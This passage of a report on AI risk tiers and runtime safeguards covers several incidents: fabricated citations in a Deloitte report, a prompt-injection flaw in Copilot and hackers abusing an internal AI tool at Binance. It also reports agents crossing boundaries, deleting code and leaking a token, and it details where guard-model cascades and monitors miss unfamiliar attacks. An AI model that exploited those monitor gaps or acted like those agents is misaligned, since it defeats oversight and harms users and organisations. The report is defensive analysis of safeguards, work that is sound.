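In July 2025, the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The report contained invented quotes attributed to a federal court judge and cited academic work that doesn't exist. Fortune (2025) reported that a revised version removed the false quotes and citations and disclosed the use of generative AI. Deloitte maintained that the corrections didn't affect its findings.

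A middle tier seems reasonable for a tool that helps consultants draft a report. Google Cloud's middle tier requires human approval and cited sources, and a reviewer who looked up each source would have found the problem. Deloitte evidently had a review process too, since its letter of apology to the department accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). A higher tier would have added requirements, but staff who skipped the existing review might have skipped those as well.

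Nobody at either organisation appears to have caught the errors before publication. A welfare academic noticed them and contacted a journalist. DEWR passed the journalist's questions on to Deloitte and asked for an answer the same day.

It is also unclear whether the tool belonged in Deloitte's inventory or DEWR's. Deloitte's staff used it, but DEWR had licensed the software and ran it on its own cloud account, according to Accounting Times. Each organisation could reasonably have assumed that the other had assessed it.

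### The Binance theft

The Binance case is harder to classify because the AI tool was only one part of a long attack. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that hackers used a fake job interview in September 2026 to take over an engineer's computer. By October 20 they had begun to reach two more computers, and by October 29 they had entered the systems that move the exchange's funds. Binance and other platforms later froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen money.

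The hackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach the other two computers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told the newspaper that the rest of the attack was conventional and that "none of it required a model".

The tool would belong in the middle tier if it only answered engineers' questions, but in the top tier if it could change what ran on their computers. The attack makes the second seem more likely. If so, a company that treated it as an ordinary staff tool would have rated it too low.

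Strict limits on the tool might have slowed the hackers, but they probably wouldn't have prevented the theft. The hackers already controlled one engineer's computer, and they started the transfers with stolen credentials. Binance also lost time because it had to work out how to revoke access during the attack. Putting the AI tool in the top risk tier would have required an emergency stop for that tool, but the company needed one for its payment systems.

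Of the six incidents, only the Copilot flaw and perhaps the Binance theft would have called for a different initial rating. The other four could have happened in a company that had classified every registered use perfectly. These cases are too few to generalise from, but they suggest a company shouldn't judge its scheme only by whether the questionnaire gives the right rating.

### Is internal use safer?

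The Google Cloud and Stanford schemes both treat internal use as a reason for a lower tier. This seems sensible, because an employer knows who its users are, can train them, and can often correct a mistake before it reaches anyone else.

Research on AI developers gives reasons to doubt it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, argue that the models used inside leading AI companies can be riskier than the ones the public uses, for three reasons:

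- They have access to sensitive systems, such as the company's code and the equipment that trains new models.
- Outsiders don't test or criticise them.
- They are often more capable, because companies use new models internally before release.

Anthropic, for example, was using a version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. Employees may also work with versions that lack the usual safety filters.

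Ordinary deployers share some of these problems. The retailer's staff-records assistant can read every personnel file, while a chatbot on its website may need only the product catalogue. Customers complain about a bad chatbot, but an employee may never learn that a manager used the assistant to look up their pay. The third reason applies much less, because the retailer rents models that anyone can rent.

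Delaney and colleagues show that labelling a tool "internal" is a poor substitute for checking what it can reach. They don't measure how often internal use causes harm, so their argument isn't evidence that internal tools fail more often than public ones. They focus on models that misbehave and on employees who misuse them, and they exclude ordinary mistakes such as faulty code.

Incident data doesn't settle whether harm stays with the employees who use a tool. Li and colleagues examined 499 incidents involving generative AI and found that most harmed people other than the tool's user. But they cite an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, which found that the vast majority harmed the person using the system. Neither collection separates internal tools from public ones, and a mistake that hurts only a company's own staff is unlikely to reach the news.

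In three of the six incidents, outsiders could influence a tool meant for internal work, or its output reached them. Deloitte's draft became a public report, a stranger could send text to Copilot by email, and Binance's hackers operated from an employee's computer. The label "internal" correctly described the intended users in all three cases, but it didn't cover who else could influence the tool or where its output would end up.

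### Why tiers may work better than the record suggests

A list of failures in low-tier uses may make risk tiers look worse than they are. When a review stops a dangerous system, there is no incident for a database to record. Low-tier uses are also far more numerous, so they can produce most of the harms even if each one is fairly safe.

Suppose each of the 100 top-tier uses at the company with 1,000 uses would have a 20% chance of causing harm without extra checks, and the checks prevent 80% of those harms. The company would then expect 4 harms from the top tier instead of 20. The other 900 uses, with a 2% chance each, would still cause about 18. Someone who looked only at the incidents might conclude that the company was checking the wrong uses, even though each top-tier use would be ten times as likely to cause harm without the checks.

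Giving the same checks to all 900 lower-tier uses would prevent about 14 more harms, but it would take about 63 reviews to prevent each one, compared with about 6 in the top tier. The company could reasonably accept the 18 harms if none of them was likely to be very serious.

The weakness of this defence is that a company whose checks did nothing could have the same record. If its top-tier uses had only a 4% chance of causing harm, it would also see 4 harms in the top tier and 18 elsewhere, having paid for 100 reviews that prevented nothing. Counting incidents cannot distinguish this company from one whose checks work.

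Evidence on who discovers incidents has the same limitation. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) studied 480 incidents and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits exposed the rest. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the database probably leaves out many problems that companies found and fixed before anyone else knew. Companies may therefore notice their own failures more often than the 5% figure suggests.

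The study also reports that 87.5% of the internally detected incidents at least partly met the EU AI Act's standard for monitoring after launch, compared with 5.3% of the others. Part of this difference follows from the method, which makes it weaker evidence for internal monitoring. The study used the way an incident came to light as one sign that monitoring existed, so incidents that a company detected itself were bound to score better.

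A company can examine its own checks more directly by recording which use cases its reviewers rejected or changed and which outputs its guard models blocked. But almost everything a guard model blocks may be harmless, as in the earlier chatbot example, so a company that counted every block as a prevented harm could overstate the benefit more than a thousandfold.

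## What can catch harm in uses that were rated low risk?

A deployer can catch some of the harm in uses rated low risk without fully reviewing every use. It can run a quick check on everything, pass doubtful requests to a slower check, limit what its tools can do, and have people review a random sample. Automatic checks work best on familiar harms, while limits on tools can also contain harms that nobody foresaw. Random review finds common errors but is nearly useless for catching rare disasters.

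### A cheap check on every use

Many tiering schemes would let the retailer's meeting summariser run without runtime screening. That made more sense when screening was expensive. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares the costs of several detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A classifier that uses only the words and phrases in a prompt cost $0.17 per million requests on a rented server, while a guard model with 2 billion parameters cost $13.54.

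At the lower price, checking about 176 million requests costs as much as one hour of work by an employee paid $30 an hour. A company could easily spend more on deciding which uses deserve such a check than on running it for every use. Tiers are still useful for rationing reviews and human approval, which are expensive.

A check that runs on every AI use also covers uses that someone rated too low. If the company puts the check on the connection that all its AI tools share, it can also cover tools that nobody registered. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a similar arrangement at the software company Gusto, which sends its agents' tool traffic through one controlled gateway that inspects prompts.

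False alarms are a bigger obstacle than computing costs. In the earlier chatbot example, a guard model that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests broke even at one harmful request in 727,000. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's newer safeguard refuses 0.05% of requests. With a false alarm rate that low and negligible running costs, the check would break even at about one harmful request in 16 million. But this safeguard looks for a narrow set of dangers, and a broader filter would probably raise more false alarms.

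A simple check can't detect a wrong answer that looks harmless. The delivery company DoorDash found that wrong answers from its support chatbot for couriers could "sound natural and legitimate" (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation*). It therefore compares each answer with its help articles, and a language model examines any answer that doesn't match closely. The company says this cut invented answers by 90%. But the method needs a trusted text to compare with, and an answer copied from an outdated article would pass.

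An unfair ranking is even harder to catch, because it shows only when someone compares the scores of different groups over hundreds of applications. The comparison takes little computing, but it requires information about applicants that the retailer may not have.

### Sorting requests instead of uses

A risk tier treats all requests within a use alike, even though a low-risk tool can receive a few harmful requests and most requests to a high-risk tool are harmless. A chain of checks assesses each request individually. A fast classifier screens every request and passes doubtful ones to a slower, more accurate check.

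Suppose the fast check takes 5 ms and sends 10% of requests to the slow check, which takes 500 ms. The average delay is 5 + 0.10 × 500 = 55 ms, about a ninth of the delay from running the slow check on every request. For 90% of requests the delay is only 5 ms, which few users would notice, but for the other 10% it is 505 ms.

If the fast check sends 95% of harmful requests to the slow check, and the slow check recognises 90% of those, the chain catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of harmful requests. It misses 14.5%, compared with 10% for a slow check that screened every request and caught 90% of the harmful ones. In return, the company saves most of the computing and usually gets fewer false alarms, because both checks have to flag a harmless request before the chain blocks it.

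*Agentic Security* (2026) works through an example in which 5% of the items are real problems. With one check, 14% of the alerts are correct, and adding a second check behind it raises this to 57%. The 57% figure assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently. If the second check repeats all of the first one's false alarms, it removes none of them and adds delay. The paper concludes that two prompts to the same model work as a single check with added delay.

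Anthropic's experience suggests that this is too strict. Its coding agent, Claude Code, uses a chain to decide which actions can go ahead without human approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a model first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model reads the same text again and reasons in writing before it decides. On 10,000 real actions, the second step cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%.

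Adding the second step also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real cases. The first step caught about 93% of the dangerous actions and the second confirmed about 89% of those, much as in the example above. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

A check that misses 17% may still be better than relying on human approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for permission. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. However, they had less reason to be careful because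 they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Two other chains from AI developers saved a lot of computing without an obvious loss of accuracy. One is Anthropic's safeguard against weapons requests, described earlier. Testers trying to break it found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with two in 226,000 for an earlier version with a single guard model. Those counts are too small to show that the chain is safer. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores of the probe and the guard model instead of replacing the probe's score with the guard model's. This works well because the two tend to make different mistakes.

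Google's version relies on its probe when the probe's score is clearly high or low, and sends only the uncertain cases to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that this made slightly fewer errors than the language model alone, although the margins of error overlap, and that it cost about a fiftieth as much.

The first stage doesn't have to judge harm. In OpenAI's safeguard against biological misuse, a fast classifier first sorts by topic, and a reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the answer (*Exstill*, 2026).

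### A chain in daily use at DoorDash

DoorDash also screens the messages that couriers and customers send each other. People write these messages, but a deployer could screen a chatbot's output in the same way. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes the first version, which had three layers. A free moderation service cleared about 90% of messages, a fast language model cleared most of the rest, and a slower one scored the remaining 0.2% for profanity, threats and sexual content.

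After several months, DoorDash used about 10 million examples from this system to train its own classifier, which now handles 99.8% of messages alone. The expensive model reads the rest. Checking most messages takes less than 300 ms, but the few that look unsafe can take up to three seconds.

Pereira reports that low- and medium-severity incidents have fallen by 50% since the launch. DoorDash also gave couriers new ways to cancel deliveries, so the screening may not account for the whole drop. The figure doesn't cover severe incidents or measure how many abusive messages the classifier clears. If the new classifier was trained on labels from the old system, it may have learned that system's mistakes too.

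### Unfamiliar attacks

A chain can fail badly when an attack differs from the ones its first stage learned from. Majhi and Kramár's teams measured this, as did *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026), which covers attacks on websites. That study left one type of attack out of the training data and then tested whether the first stage would pass it on.

| First stage | Familiar attacks it flagged | Unfamiliar attacks it flagged |
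|---|---|---|
| Majhi and colleagues: a word-based classifier for jailbreaks | 96% | 26%, from collections it hadn't trained on |
| Kisielewicz and colleagues: a small language model for web attacks | Nearly all | 50–81%, depending on the training run |
| Kramár and colleagues: a simple probe for cyberattack requests | 86% | 1%, when the request was inside a very long prompt |

The slower stage often can't correct these mistakes because the misjudged cases never reach it. In the test by Majhi and colleagues, the early stages wrongly cleared 2,307 of 3,196 unfamiliar attacks, mostly with high confidence. The final stage recovered only 397, so the whole chain missed about 60% of the attacks.

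Sending everything to the final stage would have caught 97.5% of the attacks. But the published figures imply that the final stage's model also wrongly flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts in the test, so it would be hard to use on ordinary traffic.

Better first stages can reduce the problem. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed only 3% of the attacks in long prompts. Kisielewicz and colleagues also tested Jev and Clef, two commercial models that answer questions with a probability, without training them on any of the attacks. Both sent at least 97.6% of each type of attack to the next stage, along with no more than 5% of harmless requests. The attacks are public, so the models' training data may already have included them. Jev sent on all nine attacks published after its release and Clef sent on four of five, but these samples are too small to show whether earlier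 exposure affected the results.

A chain isn't always faster either. In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) put a conventional classifier that takes 39 ms in front of a model that takes 22 ms, and the chain averaged 42 ms. A chain saves time only if the first check takes less time than the second check's time multiplied by the share of requests the first check settles. In the earlier example, that limit is 0.90 × 500 = 450 ms.

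A weak first stage can also miss too many cases to justify the work it saves. *WebOverlay* (2026) tested a faster detector in front of a slower model that finds pop-ups covering web pages. Halving the slower model's work meant missing about a third of the real pop-ups, so the paper recommends running the slower model on everything when a missed case matters.

### Limiting what a tool can do

Restricting what an AI system can do can stop an attack that nobody has detected. If the meeting summariser can't send anything outside the company, hidden instructions in a transcript can't make it email the notes to a competitor. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends giving an agent only the permissions its current task requires and removing them afterwards, a principle known as least privilege.

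Agents often have far more access than their task needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an agent can typically use every tool connected to it, whatever the task. Developers can list the access a conventional program needs because its functions are known, but that list is much harder to write for a language model, which can attempt almost anything.

Software has to enforce the limit, since an agent may not follow a written rule. In a small test of coding agents, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) found that agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs when they had a neutral rules file and no technical barrier. That rate, one run in 15, would be far too high for an agent that handles payments.

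Spending limits can be much cheaper than human approval. Having a clerk approve all 500 of the refund agent's daily payments would cost $500, as estimated earlier. If the agent can pay up to $50 without approval and 5% of refunds are larger, the clerk approves only 25 payments a day, which costs $25. The retailer could still lose up to $23,750 a day on the other 475, so it also needs a limit on the daily total. Checking a payment against a limit takes almost no computing and doesn't need a guard model.

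The main drawback is that the limits take staff time to set up and maintain. Anthropic describes isolating an agent from other systems as "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new ability. Garner Health, which gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees, found managing permissions tedious.

Limits also tend to loosen over time. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without asking them first. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week, so a company that never rechecks its limits may soon have much weaker ones.

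Making actions reversible also reduces the need for screening. Claude Code can read files and edit those in the current project without a check, because reading changes nothing and programmers can restore earlier versions of edited files. Only riskier actions, such as running commands, go to the chain.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to commands whose effects nobody can predict from their text. The same clean-up command might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Their system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and passes the changes to a language model for review. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the earlier version.

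Across 682 tasks, an agent caused harm in 6.7% of them with Caper and 19.7% with no check. With five systems that judged only the text, it caused harm in 14.8–18.8%. Caper took a median of 3.2 seconds to approve a command, about as long as the same model took without seeing the effects. Running the command in isolation added about half a second, and the extra cost was about a fifth of a cent per task.

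Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, such as an email or a payment, so Wu and colleagues blocked network access in their tests. The retailer could make refunds partly reversible by holding each one for a day before sending the money. Customers would wait longer, but staff could cancel a batch of fraudulent claims.

Limits do little about harm that comes from information rather than actions. The staff-records assistant can reveal a colleague's pay even if it can't change any files. The applicant ranker may have no power to act, but recruiters who trust its scores can still reject good candidates.

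### Random review and the rule of three

To find out what its tiers and filters miss, a company has to look at requests that nothing flagged. When DoorDash tested an image-screening service, staff reviewed the images it flagged and a sample of those it didn't. For the support chatbot, people read a random selection of conversations and compare their judgements with the automatic checks' results.

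A review can find no harm even when a use does cause some. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. As noted earlier, about 3,000 cases without harm therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. That still allows up to about 1,000 harms in a million requests.

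The table gives the chance that a review of 3,000 random requests will find at least one harm.

| True rate of harm | Harms in a million requests | Chance that the review finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 26% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 3% |

If the summariser credits 1% of decisions to the wrong person, the reviewers will find about 30 examples, enough to estimate the rate and see what went wrong. But if one request in 100,000 leads to a serious data leak, they will probably find no examples.

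At two minutes per request and $30 an hour, reviewing 3,000 requests costs $3,000. To show that the rate of harm is below 1 in 100,000, the company would have to review 300,000 requests and find all of them harmless, which would cost $300,000. For a disaster that rare, the company would do better to limit the possible damage.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every harm they see. If they recognise only half, 3,000 apparently harmless requests support an upper limit of about 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000. A reviewer checking the staff-records assistant has to open the original file, because a wrong answer may look reasonable.

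The sample also has to suit the question. If the company spreads 3,000 reviews evenly over 60 low-tier uses, each use gets 50, and a use with no harm in those 50 requests could still have a harm rate of about 6%. Fifty reviews are enough to spot a tool that often fails, but not to show that any one tool is safe. Reviewing only requests that the classifier found doubtful would turn up more problems per hour of review, but it would miss the confident mistakes that Majhi and colleagues found.

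A company can sample classifications in the same way. Suppose independent assessors examined a random 300 of the 3,166 US federal entries without a high-impact label and judged that six should have one. That would turn the earlier guess of about 63 missed uses into an estimate based on a sample, with a plausible range of roughly 20 to 140. The review would take far less work than reassessing every entry.

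### Feeding incidents back into the tiers

Incidents and near misses can reveal problems that a random sample is too small to find. In a near miss, something goes wrong but causes no harm, for example when a clerk notices a fraudulent refund just before it goes out. Near misses are usually more common than disasters, so a company can learn from them before a disaster happens.

In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes that public bodies review incidents and near misses every three or six months and agree in advance on events that trigger stricter controls. For instance, the retailer could decide to require human approval for every payment if the refund agent makes more than five duplicate payments in a week. Setting the trigger in advance prevents an argument about whether the problem is serious enough to act on while the losses continue. Nobody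 has yet tested Xavier's framework in practice.

When a tool fails, the company should also check other tools that could fail the same way. If hidden instructions in an email make one assistant reveal private files, as in the Copilot flaw, the company should look for every other tool that reads messages from strangers, whatever its risk tier. It may also need to change its questionnaire, because it will make the same mistake again if the form has no question about who can send text to a tool.

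Developers use failures to improve their checks. Anthropic keeps a log of its agents' mistakes, such as deleting shared code after misreading an instruction and uploading an employee's login token. It used such cases to tune Claude Code's automatic check. DoorDash turns new chatbot problems into tests that run whenever someone changes the chatbot's instructions.

Repeating old tests matters because a fix can cause new failures. When outside testers found attacks that got past Claude Code's check, Anthropic strengthened the check and had the testers try a separate set of attacks. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

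Feedback works only if people report what went wrong. An owner who expects a report to move their tool into a higher tier has a reason to keep quiet, especially about a near miss that nobody else noticed. The company could let staff report problems without going through the tool's owner, and compare those reports with the errors found in random reviews. If reviewers regularly see errors in a tool that has no reported incidents, the lack of reports is weak evidence that the tool is safe.
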